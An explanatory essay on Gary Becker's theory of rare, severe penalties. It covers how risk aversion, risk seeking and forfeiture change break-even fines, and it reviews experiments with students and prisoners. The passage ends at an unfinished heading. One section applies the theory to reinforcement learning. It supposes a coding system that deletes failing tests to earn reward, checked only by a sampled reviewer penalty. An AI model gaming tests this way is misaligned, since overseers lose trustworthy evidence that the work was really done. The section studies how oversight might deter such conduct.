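# How risk attitudes and misjudged probabilities limit the use of severe, rare penalties

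## What does Becker's result say, and what does it assume?

An authority that wants people to obey a rule can mainly adjust two things: the certainty of punishment, meaning the probability that it detects and punishes a violation, and its severity, meaning the size of the penalty. Certainty is expensive because detection takes inspectors, auditors, police and courts, whereas a higher fine costs almost nothing to write into law. The American economist Gary Becker therefore argued in a 1968 article, republished as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, that if people respond only to the expected penalty (its probability multiplied by its size), the cheapest way to enforce a rule is to check very rarely and punish very severely. How far that advice holds depends on how people weigh risk, small probabilities and delay.

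Part of Becker's idea is much older. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace economic writing on punishment to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century, and find little after Bentham until Becker. Bentham held that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be", but he took the chance of capture as given and asked only what the penalty should be. Becker let the authority choose both, which turned a rule for setting fines into an argument about how much to spend on policing.

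### The model

The notation follows *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011). A person who obeys the rule has income y0, and violating it raises that income by b. The enforcer detects the violation with probability p, in which case the violator pays a penalty F. This penalty is the money value of everything the violator suffers as a result, including prison, lost reputation and any gain the enforcer takes back.

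Three examples illustrate that last convention. A thief steals goods worth b; if the police catch him, they impound the goods and a court adds a fine f, so F = b + f. A taxpayer hides income and saves b in tax; after an audit, she owes b plus a surcharge on it. A factory emits more than the legal limit and saves the cost of cleaner equipment; after an inspection, it must pay that cost plus a fine. The same model fits an employer who monitors an employee, where economists use the term "boiling in oil" for a contract with a terrible sanction and hardly any monitoring.

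To predict what the person does, the model needs a rule for comparing a sure income with a gamble. Becker uses expected utility. Each possible income y has a utility u(y), a number for how much the person values having it. The value of a gamble is the average of these utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the person takes whichever option has the higher value. So the person obeys if

p · u(y0 + b − F) + (1 − p) · u(y0 + b) ≤ u(y0).

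Now suppose the person is risk neutral, that is, indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its average. Utility is then linear in money and u(y) can simply be y. The left side becomes y0 + b − pF, the y0 cancels, and what remains is

pF ≥ b.

The expected penalty, pF, must be at least as large as the gain, b. (If they are equal, the person is indifferent, and we assume he obeys.) The smallest penalty that deters is therefore F = b/p, the break-even penalty.

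The table shows this calculation for a gain of $100 in a population of 10,000 people, assuming that each check costs $50, covers one person and finds any violation.

| Probability of detection p | Break-even penalty b/p | Penalty if b = $100 | Checks needed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | $100 | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.1 | 10b | $1,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.01 | 100b | $10,000 | 100 | $5,000 |
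| 0.001 | 1,000b | $100,000 | 10 | $500 |

Real probabilities of detection fall within this range. Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s: an arrest for 13.8 per cent of burglaries, an audit of 1.7 per cent of individual tax returns, and an arrest for roughly 3 in 1,000 instances of drunk driving. The corresponding break-even penalties are about 7, 59 and 333 times the offender's gain, b. Actual penalties can be far lower. The usual civil surcharge on underpaid American tax was 20 per cent, which makes F equal to 1.2b and the expected cost of hiding a dollar of tax about two cents. *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness* (Rablen, 2012) puts the maximum penalty in the United States and Britain at twice the evaded tax, or 2b, which deters a risk-neutral person only if the chance of detection is at least one half.

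### Why the enforcer saves by checking less

Becker counts three losses to society: the harm from violations (net of what violators gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. If the enforcer halves p and doubles F, pF stays the same, so risk-neutral people commit as many violations as before and the harm is unchanged. Half as many people are punished, each twice as severely, so the total punishment is also the same. But catching people costs less. This holds for any starting combination of p and F, so the enforcer can repeat the step, and Becker concludes that the total loss is smallest with p "arbitrarily close to zero" and the penalty correspondingly high.

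Serge-Christophe Kolm, a French economist, gave the conclusion its best-known name in *A note on optimum tax evasion* (1973), a paper on tax audits: hang offenders with probability zero. The phrase is a slight exaggeration, because at p = 0 the expected penalty pF is zero for every finite F and deters no one. The enforcer can only bring p close to zero. Wealth limits how close, because a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. If the offender's wealth is W, the lowest probability that still deters is b/W. Polinsky and Shavell show that for risk-neutral people the best fine is then the whole of W, because with any smaller fine the enforcer could raise F, lower p and save money.

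The argument also assumes that the enforcer carries out checks at the promised rate. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) examines an enforcer that adjusts its monitoring as data come in. The monitoring probability needed to deter a violation is still the gain divided by the penalty. But if the enforcer cannot commit in advance, whether a higher penalty reduces violations depends on how the enforcer uses the data. Becker's prescription works under the best monitoring policy in that analysis.

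### What has to be true of the person

Becker denied that his approach presupposes perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. For his general claim, that violations fall when either p or F rises, this seems fair. The extreme result needs much more. It needs people to respond to the product pF and to nothing else, so that a tenfold cut in p and a tenfold rise in F cancel exactly, however small p already is. Becker did not think real offenders were like this; he read the crime statistics as a sign that they like risk. Four assumptions lead to b/p, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

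1. Utility is linear in money. Losing 100b is exactly a hundred times as bad as losing b.
2. The person uses the probability at face value. A chance of 1 in 1,000 gets one tenth of the weight of a chance of 1 in 100.
3. The person knows the probability. A driver whom the police have never stopped has to get the figure from somewhere, and the model is silent on where.
4. Delay does not matter. The gain usually comes at once and the penalty months or years later, but the condition pF ≥ b compares them as if they came together.

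Dropping one assumption, recomputing the break-even penalty and comparing it with b/p shows how much it matters when that assumption fails. If someone acts as if detection were half as likely as it is, his break-even penalty is 2b/p, twice the risk-neutral figure at every p. This is a minor problem for the enforcer, who can double the fine once and then keep substituting higher fines for checks as before.

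How this comparison changes as p falls matters more. Suppose the break-even penalty were twice b/p at p = 0.1 but twenty times b/p at p = 0.01. The penalty would then have to rise from 20b to 2,000b, a hundredfold increase for a tenfold cut in checks, and would soon exceed what offenders own. If no finite penalty deters below some probability, the enforcer cannot reduce checks past that point. The break-even penalty can also be lower than b/p, in which case rare, severe enforcement works even better than Becker's formula predicts.

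### Deterring people and making good policy

Much of the literature that qualifies Becker's result is about whether an authority should use rare, severe penalties, which is a separate question from whether they deter.

Wrongful punishment calls for only a modest increase in the penalty to maintain deterrence, but it can impose very large losses on a few innocent people. Suppose that a check clears 10 per cent of the violators it examines and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of the innocent. A violator then expects to pay 0.9pF and an obedient person 0.05pF. Obeying saves the difference, 0.85pF, so the break-even penalty rises by about 18 per cent at every p, to 1.18b/p. If the gain from a violation, b, is $100 and the probability of a check, p, is 0.001, about 50 of every million people who obey the rule will wrongly pay some $118,000 each. At p = 0.1, the same error rates would make 5,000 innocent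 people pay about $1,180 each. The total is the same, so risk-neutral people would not care which system they lived under, though most others probably would.

Polinsky and Shavell discuss further objections. One patrol may catch litterers, speeding drivers and people who run red lights. If an authority raises the fine for littering and cuts patrols, it also lowers the chance of catching the other offenders, and the penalties for the gravest offences may already be at their maximum, so they can't be raised to compensate. Severe penalties for lesser crimes also remove a reason for restraint. A kidnapper who already faces the heaviest sentence risks no further punishment by killing the victim. Dhami and al-Nowaihi add that very large fines give officials and offenders something to bargain over, and that the public may reject such fines as unfair.

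Some objections apply to both questions. Becker observed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. If they do, raising F also lowers p, even though no one chose to lower it, and the expected penalty may not rise. This problem affects deterrence itself, but it comes from the courts rather than from how offenders weigh risk.

### The same threshold in a trained system

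A version of Becker's problem arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a computer system by trial and error with numerical rewards. The system chooses actions according to a policy, which usually gives each available action a probability. One run through a task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training alternates between sampling episodes under the current policy and using their returns to update the policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods, makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works through the case of a negative return, which lowers the probability of the action that the system took.

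Suppose a system learns to write software and earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. Deleting a failing test earns b more than fixing the program. A reviewer checks a random fraction p of episodes and subtracts F whenever a test was deleted. This is a sampled penalty, a negative reward that applies only when a random check finds the act. On average, deletion changes the return by b − pF, so a policy that maximizes expected reward avoids deletion when pF exceeds b. With b = 1 and p = 0.01, the break-even penalty is 100.

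The standard objective in reinforcement learning closely resembles that of Becker's risk-neutral offender. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) notes that choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximizing expected utility. Reward takes the place of utility and isn't transformed, so a penalty of 100 counts exactly a hundred times as much as a penalty of 1. Each reward is weighted by its true probability, and delay makes no difference if the designer doesn't discount later rewards. In theory, then, the standard objective satisfies the assumptions that are doubtful for people.

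The objective, however, describes the policy that training aims for, while the updates use returns from a limited number of sampled episodes. When p is small, those episodes may contain no penalty. Whether a policy trained this way behaves like a risk-neutral offender is an open question, which we cannot answer from the formula b/p.

A language model can read about a penalty in its instructions without having received one in training. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) uses Becker's account to predict that such a model's compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the stated penalty, and that the wording of the rule should make no difference. The paper contrasts this with a prediction from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who argues that people obey mainly when they regard the authority behind a rule as legitimate. If this is also true of language models, a rule from a recognized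 authority should produce more compliance than the same constraint presented as a calculation of penalties.

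## Does risk aversion strengthen or weaken the case for rare, severe penalties?

Risk aversion strengthens the case if the aim is to deter people at the lowest enforcement cost, but can weaken it if the aim is to benefit society. At the same expected penalty, a small chance of a large fine deters a risk-averse person more than a large chance of a small one. But some people violate the rule anyway, and bearing the risk of a large fine harms them by more than their fines raise in revenue. So an enforcer who could deter people with fewer checks may still have good reason to make more.

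### Why the break-even penalty falls

A risk-averse person has a concave utility function: its slope gets steeper as income falls, so losing a second $100 hurts more than losing the first. Write w = y0 + b for the income of a violator who escapes. The threat of a penalty lowers the expected utility of violating by

p · [u(w) − u(w − F)].

Now keep the expected penalty at a constant k, so that p = k/F. The loss becomes

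k · [u(w) − u(w − F)] / F.

The part after k is the average slope of the utility function between w − F and w. A larger F extends that range to lower incomes, where a risk-averse person's utility function is steeper, so the average slope and the loss both rise. For a risk-neutral person, the slope is the same everywhere, so the loss depends only on k.

The same reasoning shows that a fine of b/p is more than enough to deter a risk-averse person. The gain b raises utility by b times the average slope of the utility function over the top b dollars of income. A fine of b/p, imposed with probability p, lowers expected utility by b times the average slope over a longer range, which is steeper on average because it extends to lower incomes. The break-even penalty for a risk-averse person is therefore below b/p whenever p is less than 1, and the gap widens as p falls.

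Take a person with wealth of $1,000, a gain of $10 and logarithmic utility, u(y) = ln y. He is indifferent when p ln(1010 − F) + (1 − p) ln 1010 = ln 1000, which gives

F = 1010 · [1 − (1000/1010)^(1/p)].

| Probability of detection p | Break-even penalty if risk neutral | Break-even penalty with logarithmic utility | Expected penalty with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
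| 0.1 | $100 | $96 | $9.57 |
| 0.02 | $500 | $396 | $7.92 |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $637 | $6.37 |
| 0.005 | $2,000 | $872 | $4.36 |

If the enforcer halves p from 0.02 to 0.01, the risk-neutral formula requires doubling the fine, but for this person an increase of 61 per cent is enough. *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, an undated Amherst College course handout, derives the corresponding result for small changes. With logarithmic utility, a 1 per cent rise in the fine lowers the expected utility of crime by more than a 1 per cent rise in p does. At p = 0.02 and a fine of $396, the reduction is about 1.3 times as large.

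The last row is also relevant to the limit that wealth sets. A risk-neutral violator with $1,010 to lose ignores any affordable fine once p drops below about 0.0099. Logarithmic utility has no such threshold, because it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If utility is instead the square root of wealth, which is also concave, the threshold is about 0.005, half the risk-neutral figure. Dhami and al-Nowaihi state the general result that, under expected utility, penalties of unlimited severity completely deter risk-neutral and risk-averse people, however small p becomes.

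The proof uses only the curvature of u, so it would also apply to a trained system designed to maximize a concave function of its return.

### What risk costs the people who still violate

In Becker's argument, a fine is a transfer in which the state gains what the violator loses. When the violator is risk-averse, the state gains less than the violator loses. Every fine in the third column of the table is as bad for this person as losing $10 for certain, but the state collects an average of only $9.57 at p = 0.1 and $6.37 at p = 0.01. The remaining $3.63 at p = 0.01 is the cost of bearing risk. Nobody receives it, so society loses that amount each time someone violates the rule.

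Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, first proved that this cost can make the best fine smaller than the maximum. In their model, people have one of two levels of gain from the violation, and social welfare includes everyone's expected utility, even that of violators. Some people are not deterred, and should not be, because their gain exceeds the harm they do.

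*On Law Enforcement with Boundedly Rational Actors* (Jolls 2004) quotes a parking example from a textbook by Polinsky that illustrates the argument. Double parking causes $10 of congestion, and the cheapest policy is to hire a part-time inspector for $500 a year, catch one violator in a thousand and fine each one caught $10,000. The expected fine is then $10. A driver who values the stop at $15 should double-park, since she gains more than others lose.

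Suppose every driver has $20,000 and logarithmic utility, and the gain from parking is convenience rather than cash. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 is then as bad as a sure loss of $13.86. Drivers who value the stop between $10 and $13.86 don't park, although their parking would do more good than harm. Those who value it more still park, and each bears a risk as bad as a sure loss of $3.86, on top of the expected fine of $10.

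The enforcer can correct the first problem by cutting the fine to $7,871, which brings the burden on each driver back to $10. That still leaves $2.13 of risk per violation. The enforcer can reduce that risk further without weakening deterrence only by raising p and cutting the fine again.

| Probability of detection p | Fine that weighs like a sure $10 | Expected fine | Cost of risk per violation | Cost of risk for 10,000 violations |
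|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $7,871 | $7.87 | $2.13 | $21,300 |
| 0.01 | $976 | $9.76 | $0.24 | $2,400 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $9.98 | $0.02 | $200 |

If drivers double-park 10,000 times a year at these penalties, raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts risk costs by about $18,900 a year, which is worthwhile if the additional inspections cost less than that. Raising p further to 0.1 saves only about $2,200 more. The best policy is to add inspections until the next one would cost more than the risk it removes, and the fine at that point may be far below the $20,000 a driver owns.

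In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell sketch a proof that, when people are risk-averse, the best fine must be below the maximum if detection is cheap enough. If it cost nothing to catch everyone, the best policy would be to do so (p = 1) and set the fine equal to the harm, and nobody would bear any risk. By continuity, the best fine must still be below the maximum when detection costs slightly more than nothing. When detection is expensive, the savings from checking less can outweigh the burden of risk, and the maximum fine may remain the best one.

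How far the fine should fall also depends on wealth. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) expect a smaller reduction for rich people because they assume risk aversion declines with income.

For prison, by contrast, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that risk aversion strengthens the case for the longest possible sentence. Suppose that each additional year in prison is harder to bear than the one before, so that people are risk averse about sentences. The enforcer can then lengthen the sentence and cut p more than proportionally without losing deterrence, so the expected time in prison falls. This saves the state money because it pays for every year served, whereas a fall in the expected fine reduces its revenue.

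### Acts that nobody should commit

The double-parking argument relies on violations that do more good than harm. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow 1989, a working paper published as an article in 1992) shows that a similar problem arises with acts society would like to eliminate, such as tax evasion and theft. Because wealth caps the fine, complete deterrence may cost more than it is worth. The people with the most to gain then continue to violate and bear the risk of being fined.

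An enforcer can respond by lowering the fine, which reduces the risk for each violator but usually requires more checks than the maximum fine would. Or it can keep the fine at its maximum and check more often, which reduces the number of violators. Kaplow gives a numerical example of each. If one of his units is taken as $1,000, everyone starts with $12,000 and each violation does $1,000 of harm. Nine people in ten would gain $100 from a violation, and one in ten would gain $1,000.

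In his first example, checks are very cheap. If people are risk neutral, the best policy is a fine of about $12,010 with p = 0.0083, which deters only those who would gain $100. Deterring those who would gain more would cost money and prevent no net harm. If people are risk averse, the best policy is a fine of $13,000 with p = 0.0394, which deters everybody. Enforcement then costs about a quarter of a cent per person, whereas leaving those with larger gains undeterred would impose risk costs of more than $1 per person. The enforcer should therefore check almost five times as often, purely to keep people from exposing themselves to the fine.

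In the second example, the cost of checking rises steeply with p. Deterring everyone would cost more than $940 per person, nearly as much as all the harm it would prevent, so the enforcer deters only people with small gains. The best fine is $9,840 with p = 0.006, although people could pay about $11,900. Raising the fine to that maximum would let the enforcer lower p to 0.0044 and still deter the same people. This would save about 36 cents per person on checks but raise the cost of risk by about 67 cents.

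In the second example, the best p is 0.006, lower than the 0.0083 that would be best if people were risk-neutral. Risk aversion gives the enforcer a reason to check more, but it also makes people easier to deter, and here the second effect is larger. Kaplow finds that, in general, the best p, the best fine and the best level of deterrence can each be higher or lower than under risk neutrality.

The best fine is higher in the first example because the maximum is higher. Once everyone obeys, nobody loses wealth to other people's violations, and a violator could use the $1,000 gain to pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell describe another way the best fine can be higher, even with p unchanged. At a given p, the best fine is usually lower for a risk-averse population, both because a smaller fine is enough to deter people and because it exposes violators to less risk. But a higher fine may deter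 so many people that the total risk falls, since fewer of them face the fine.

### When the objection fails

A fault-based rule penalizes people only for failing to meet a standard, so if everyone meets it, nobody bears the risk of a fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $700 precaution that prevents $1,000 of harm. With a 25 per cent chance of detection and a fine of $4,000, the expected fine for omitting the precaution is $1,000, so people take the precaution and are never fined. The cheapest way to secure compliance is then the highest possible fine with the lowest probability of detection that works, whatever people's attitude to risk. If people are risk-averse, an even lower probability is enough.

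That conclusion assumes that courts make no mistakes. When courts punish innocent people, those who obey the law also bear risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, report that both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals generally lower the best penalty when people are risk averse. Kaplow considers people who break a rule by accident, for instance by forgetting to pay a parking meter or misreading the tax code. A very high fine may do little to change their behaviour, but it exposes them to a large loss.

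A government might also decide that the welfare of violators should not count. Polinsky and Shavell note that if it ignores the gains from a violation, it will want more deterrence, perhaps complete deterrence, which tends to favour both a higher penalty and a higher p. If it also ignores the burden of risk, the loss of fine revenue remains an objection. In the first table, the state collects $9.57 per violation at p = 0.1 but only $6.37 at p = 0.01, and other taxpayers make up the difference. A fine below the maximum can therefore still be best on fiscal grounds alone. This objection disappears only if the government ignores the revenue too, or if the penalty never produced any. Becker's prescription then stands, and risk aversion makes it cheaper to carry out.

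Kaplow assumes that people cannot insure against fines. If they could insure at a fair price, those who intended to violate would buy full cover and behave as if they were risk neutral. Insurance would therefore be another way to remove the cost of risk, but it would also remove the extra deterrence that risk aversion provides.

None of this explains why actual fines are so low. In the parking example, the cost of risk at a $100 fine is about two cents per violation, so a somewhat higher fine would barely raise it. Kaplow concedes that concern about risk is unlikely to justify fines that low. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010) find none of the proposed explanations for moderate penalties satisfactory.

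## Are offenders risk seeking, and what follows if they are?

Some offenders are probably risk seeking, but the evidence does not show that most are. Becker inferred a taste for risk from how crime appears to respond to enforcement, but the same pattern can arise among people who dislike risk. Offenders' risk attitudes affect how rare an enforcer can make checks. As p falls, a risk-seeking person's break-even penalty rises faster than b/p, so it exceeds the largest fine he can pay at a higher p than it would if he were risk neutral.

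### Becker's inference

Beccaria wrote in 1764 that the certainty of punishment prevents crime better than its severity. Becker described this as a common view among people with judicial experience, and cited early estimates for seven felonies in the American states that mostly agreed with it. He worked out what this view implies about an offender who maximizes expected utility.

Let w again be the income of a violator who escapes. The expected utility of violating is

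(1 − p) · u(w) + p · u(w − F).

If p rises by 1 per cent, this falls by 1 per cent of p · [u(w) − u(w − F)]. If F rises by 1 per cent, it falls by about 1 per cent of pF · u′(w − F), where u′ is the slope of the utility function. Dividing both by pF shows that the rise in p has the larger effect when

[u(w) − u(w − F)] / F > u′(w − F).

The left side is the average slope of the utility function between w − F and w, and the right side is its slope at w − F. A concave function never satisfies the condition because it is steepest at the bottom of that range, while a convex function always does because it gets steeper as income rises. Under expected utility, a person with convex utility is risk seeking, so Becker concluded that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

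Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences*, illustrate the point with a 50 per cent chance of a $500 fine. Raising either the chance to 60 per cent or the fine to $600 is an increase of one fifth, and brings the expected fine to $300. The higher fine is the riskier option, because the offender loses more if caught but is more likely to escape. An offender who prefers a 50 per cent chance of losing $600 to a 60 per cent chance of losing $500 is risk seeking.

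### What convex utility does to the trade

Take the person from the earlier example, with wealth of $1,000 and a gain of $10, but let utility be the square of wealth. He is indifferent when p(1010 − F)² + (1 − p)1010² = 1000², which gives

F = 1010 − √(1010² − 20,100/p).

| Probability of detection p | Break-even penalty if risk neutral | Break-even penalty with squared utility | Expected penalty with squared utility |
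|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $105 | $10.50 |
| 0.04 | $250 | $291 | $11.62 |
| 0.02 | $500 | $887 | $17.74 |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | none | – |

When the probability of being caught, p, is 0.1, the fine needed to deter the risk-seeking offender is only 5 per cent higher than for a risk-neutral one. But if the enforcer halves p from 0.04 to 0.02, the risk seeker's fine has to triple. Below a p of about 0.0197, he will offend even if the penalty is everything he owns. For a risk-neutral person, the minimum is about 0.0099, so the enforcer has to check almost twice as often to deter the risk seeker.

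If utility is wealth raised to the power a, the floor is 1 − (1000/1010)^a, which is roughly a times the risk-neutral floor when the gain is small compared with wealth. The floor is therefore about half the risk-neutral one for square-root utility, double for squared utility and triple for cubed utility. Risk seeking of this kind limits Becker's substitution but doesn't reverse it. Above the floor, the enforcer still saves money by checking less and fining more, because a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose.

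Risk seeking also reverses the welfare objection to large fines, which is that a risk-averse violator loses more from the risk of the fine than the state collects. At p = 0.02, the risk of the fine is only as bad for this violator as a certain loss of $10, but the state collects $17.74 on average.

Prison differs from fines because the state pays for the punishment. If offenders viewed sentences as this person views fines, halving p from 0.04 to 0.02 would raise the expected time served per violation by about half. At some point, the extra cost of prisons would cancel the saving on police.

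Becker concludes that, when punishment is costly to society, the best combination of p and F normally lies where offenders are risk seeking. While offenders are risk neutral or risk averse, the enforcer can save by cutting p and raising F in proportion, so it has a reason to continue until penalties reach a level at which offenders are risk seeking. A government that followed this advice could therefore find that crime responded more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if the same offenders would have been risk averse about milder penalties.

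Selection can also make offenders respond more to certainty than to severity. Block and Gerety (1987), in *Deterring Collusion*, point out that if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, only people who like risk will still violate. The remaining violators will then respond more to certainty, whatever the risk attitudes of the people who have stopped. This explanation doesn't apply to many actual penalties, which are too low to make the expected penalty exceed the gain. For example, a taxpayer who expects to lose two cents for each dollar of tax she hides could hide it without liking risk.

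### Losing the gain as well as paying the fine

William Brown and Morgan Reynolds objected in 1973 that Becker's inference that offenders are risk seeking depends on the baseline from which he measures the penalty (described in Mungan and Klick, 2014, *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*). Becker measures it from w, which includes the gain from the crime. Brown and Reynolds measure it from the offender's income before the crime, so the same punishment counts as a smaller penalty. A 1 per cent increase in that smaller penalty takes less money from the offender and so deters less. Under their measure, even a risk-averse offender can respond more to certainty than to severity.

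The choice of baseline may look like bookkeeping, but Mungan and Klick connect it to something that happens to real offenders, the forfeiture of illegal gains. Take again the thief who loses the stolen goods, worth b, and pays a fine f if the police catch him. His expected profit is

b − p(b + f).

A 1 per cent rise in p reduces the thief's expected gain by 1 per cent of p(b + f), whereas a 1 per cent rise in the fine reduces it by 1 per cent of pf. The rise in p therefore has (b + f)/f times the effect of the rise in the fine, even though this thief is risk neutral. This is because a higher p makes him more likely both to lose the goods and to pay the fine, while a higher fine only raises what he pays if caught.

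If the goods are worth $100 and the fine is $100, a risk-neutral thief responds twice as strongly to the probability of punishment as to the size of the fine. Many people who dislike risk also respond more strongly to the probability. For a thief with wealth of $1,000 and logarithmic utility, the ratio is 1.8. If the American taxpayer who repays the hidden tax plus a surcharge of 20 per cent is risk neutral, she responds six times as strongly to the probability of an audit as to the surcharge. Someone who applied Becker's test to her responses would wrongly conclude that she loves risk.

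Becker's inference holds if severity means F = b + f, the forfeited gain plus the fine. Mungan and Klick accept this, but argue that researchers ordinarily use "severity" to mean the fine or sentence alone. Their objection therefore concerns what one can infer from data that measure severity in this narrower way, and does not challenge the mathematics of convex utility.

Losing the gain also matters less when penalties are rare and severe. At the break-even penalty, b + f equals b/p, so the factor becomes 1/(1 − p). This is 2 at p = 0.5, about 1.16 at the arrest rate for burglary, and 1.01 at p = 0.01, where the fine is about a hundred times the gain.

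Brown and Reynolds's own example is a man whom the police catch in the act of robbing an armoured car. He never gets the money, so the case resembles forfeiture, but Mungan and Klick show that certainty has a larger effect than severity on a risk-neutral robber only if the measures that raise p also foil more crimes. If the chance of interruption doesn't depend on p, raising p leaves his expected gain unchanged, and he responds equally to certainty and severity. More patrols would probably raise p and foil more crimes, whereas more detectives might raise p but interrupt few crimes in progress.

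### Other costs that come with conviction

Under expected utility, a person's attitude to risk depends only on the curvature of the utility function. William Neilson and Harold Winter (1997) used two models in which other things matter too to show that an offender can be risk averse and still respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In one, conviction changes how much a person enjoys his wealth, for instance because friends and employers avoid him. In the other, the weight he gives a probability may differ from the probability itself.

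A fixed harm from conviction, such as stigma, works much like forfeiture. A higher p makes the offender more likely to suffer the harm, but a longer sentence doesn't change its size. Mungan and Klick compare one certain day in jail with a 50 per cent chance of a week. The gamble means 3.5 days on average, so someone who cares only about days in jail and isn't risk seeking chooses the single day. If the stigma of any conviction is as bad as more than five days in jail, even a risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, because it gives them a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the stigma.

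Poverty can have the same effect. If an offender owns only $10,000, doubling a $10,000 fine changes nothing for him, but doubling the chance of having to pay it does. A person may also feel differently about risking time in prison than about risking money. Michael Block and Robert Lind showed in 1975 that offenders who discount later years in prison can be risk seeking about sentences and risk averse about money.

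Data on crime could help separate these explanations. Mungan and Klick suggest comparing people with and without a criminal record, since a second conviction adds less stigma than the first. If forfeiture is the cause, the difference between the effects of certainty and severity should be larger for theft than for assault, and larger for stolen goods that take time to sell than for stolen cash. A general taste for risk would not produce either pattern.

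### What offenders do when researchers offer them gambles

Experiments can avoid most of these problems, because the researcher sets p and F and the participants know both. *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) reports the best-known comparison of students and prisoners. Students at the University of Arizona and inmates of an Arizona state prison bid for contracts and could raise their profits by rigging the bids, at the risk of a fine. Students responded more to the size of the fine, and prisoners much more to its probability. The prisoners were no worse than the students at working out what was in their financial interest.

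The 1987 paper describes an auction of this kind in which 24 students, in groups of three to five, acted as sellers with identical costs. The lowest offer won the contract. Most groups soon bid the price down to within a cent of cost when they couldn't talk, but when they could, most reached the monopoly price, which earned a profit of $2.50 per round at the lower of two levels of demand. Later, whenever the winning price was above cost, Block and Gerety drew a ball from a bingo cage to decide whether the group had to pay a penalty. The stakes were substantial, since the students earned an average of about $65, a quarter of their usual monthly income.

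Three of the penalties had an expected value of exactly $2.50, so collusion was a fair bet.

| Chance of penalty | Penalty | Share of rounds in which students colluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5 | 72% |
| 0.25 | $10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | $25 | 12% |

If the students had been risk neutral, the three rates should have been about equal. Instead, the rare, large penalty deterred them best, as Becker's model predicts for people who dislike risk. Five of the six groups followed this pattern. But risk-averse people should refuse every fair bet, and the students accepted nearly half. Block and Gerety suspect that students colluded partly out of boredom, because doing so let them watch the draw, which was entertaining.

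The evidence on prisoners is harder to interpret. Block and Gerety mention in a footnote to the 1987 paper that, in the auctions with prisoners, they needed the many penalties that made collusion lose money on average. This suggests that prisoners often colluded when students would have stopped. Mungan and Klick report that prisoners in the 1995 experiments appeared to collude more as the penalty rose. Risk seeking could explain that only if the probability of the penalty fell at the same time, because a larger penalty at the same probability makes collusion less attractive to anyone who prefers more money to less. Both prisoners and students looked risk averse in their answers to hypothetical survey questions.

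Mungan and Klick consider these experiments the strongest evidence that offenders respond more to certainty, but they also note that the prisoners were presumably not imprisoned for bid rigging. Convex utility of total wealth also cannot account for large differences at such small stakes. For someone with $1,000 and squared utility, a 1 per cent rise in the chance of a $25 fine has only 1.3 per cent more effect than a 1 per cent rise in the fine. At the $887 fine in the earlier table, the rise in the chance has 4.6 times the effect of the rise in the fine. Prisoners who respond much more to certainty when $25 is at stake are probably judging the loss by itself rather than as a small part of their wealth. Prospect theory describes choices this way, with a value function that is convex for losses.

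A more recent experiment involves an act closer to ordinary crime. In *Deterrence Works for Criminals*, Khadjavi (2014) gave inmates of a German prison a chance to steal, some under threat of punishment and others without it, and found that the threat deterred stealing. In a 2018 version that compares the inmates with students, Khadjavi finds significantly more risk seekers among the inmates, but about 81 per cent of the inmates behaved as if they were risk neutral or risk averse.

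The evidence for Becker's prediction is mixed even among people who like risk. In *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, Engel and Nagin designed an experiment that ruled out the effects of stigma and impatience. Severity deterred risk-averse participants more, as the theory predicts. But certainty did not deter risk seekers more when the offence had a zero or positive expected value. If that result holds outside the laboratory, a taste for risk may account for little of the response to certainty that Becker set out to explain.

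Two field studies that Mungan and Klick review are also evidence against a sharp division between offenders and everyone else. Avner Bar-Ilan and Bruce Sacerdote found that drivers with and without criminal records responded equally to higher fines for running red lights in San Francisco and Israel. Joanna Shepherd found more crime after American states adopted sentencing guidelines, which make sentences more predictable. This is what one would expect if offenders disliked risk, although guidelines can change more than the spread of sentences.

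This evidence supports at most the claim that risk seekers are more common in prison than among students. Prisoners may not represent offenders in general, because offenders who take more chances may get caught more often. Age, income and life in prison could also affect how inmates gamble, and students are an unusual comparison group.

A minority of risk seekers can still be expensive for an enforcer. Suppose one person in five has the squared utility from the earlier example and everyone else is risk neutral. Each has wealth of $1,000 and would gain $10 from a violation. At p = 0.01, a fine that takes everything a violator owns deters only the risk-neutral people. To deter the risk seekers as well, the enforcer has to raise p to 0.0197 and pay for almost twice as many checks of the whole population, unless it can tell in advance who the risk seekers are.

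## What if people overweight or ignore a small chance of being caught?

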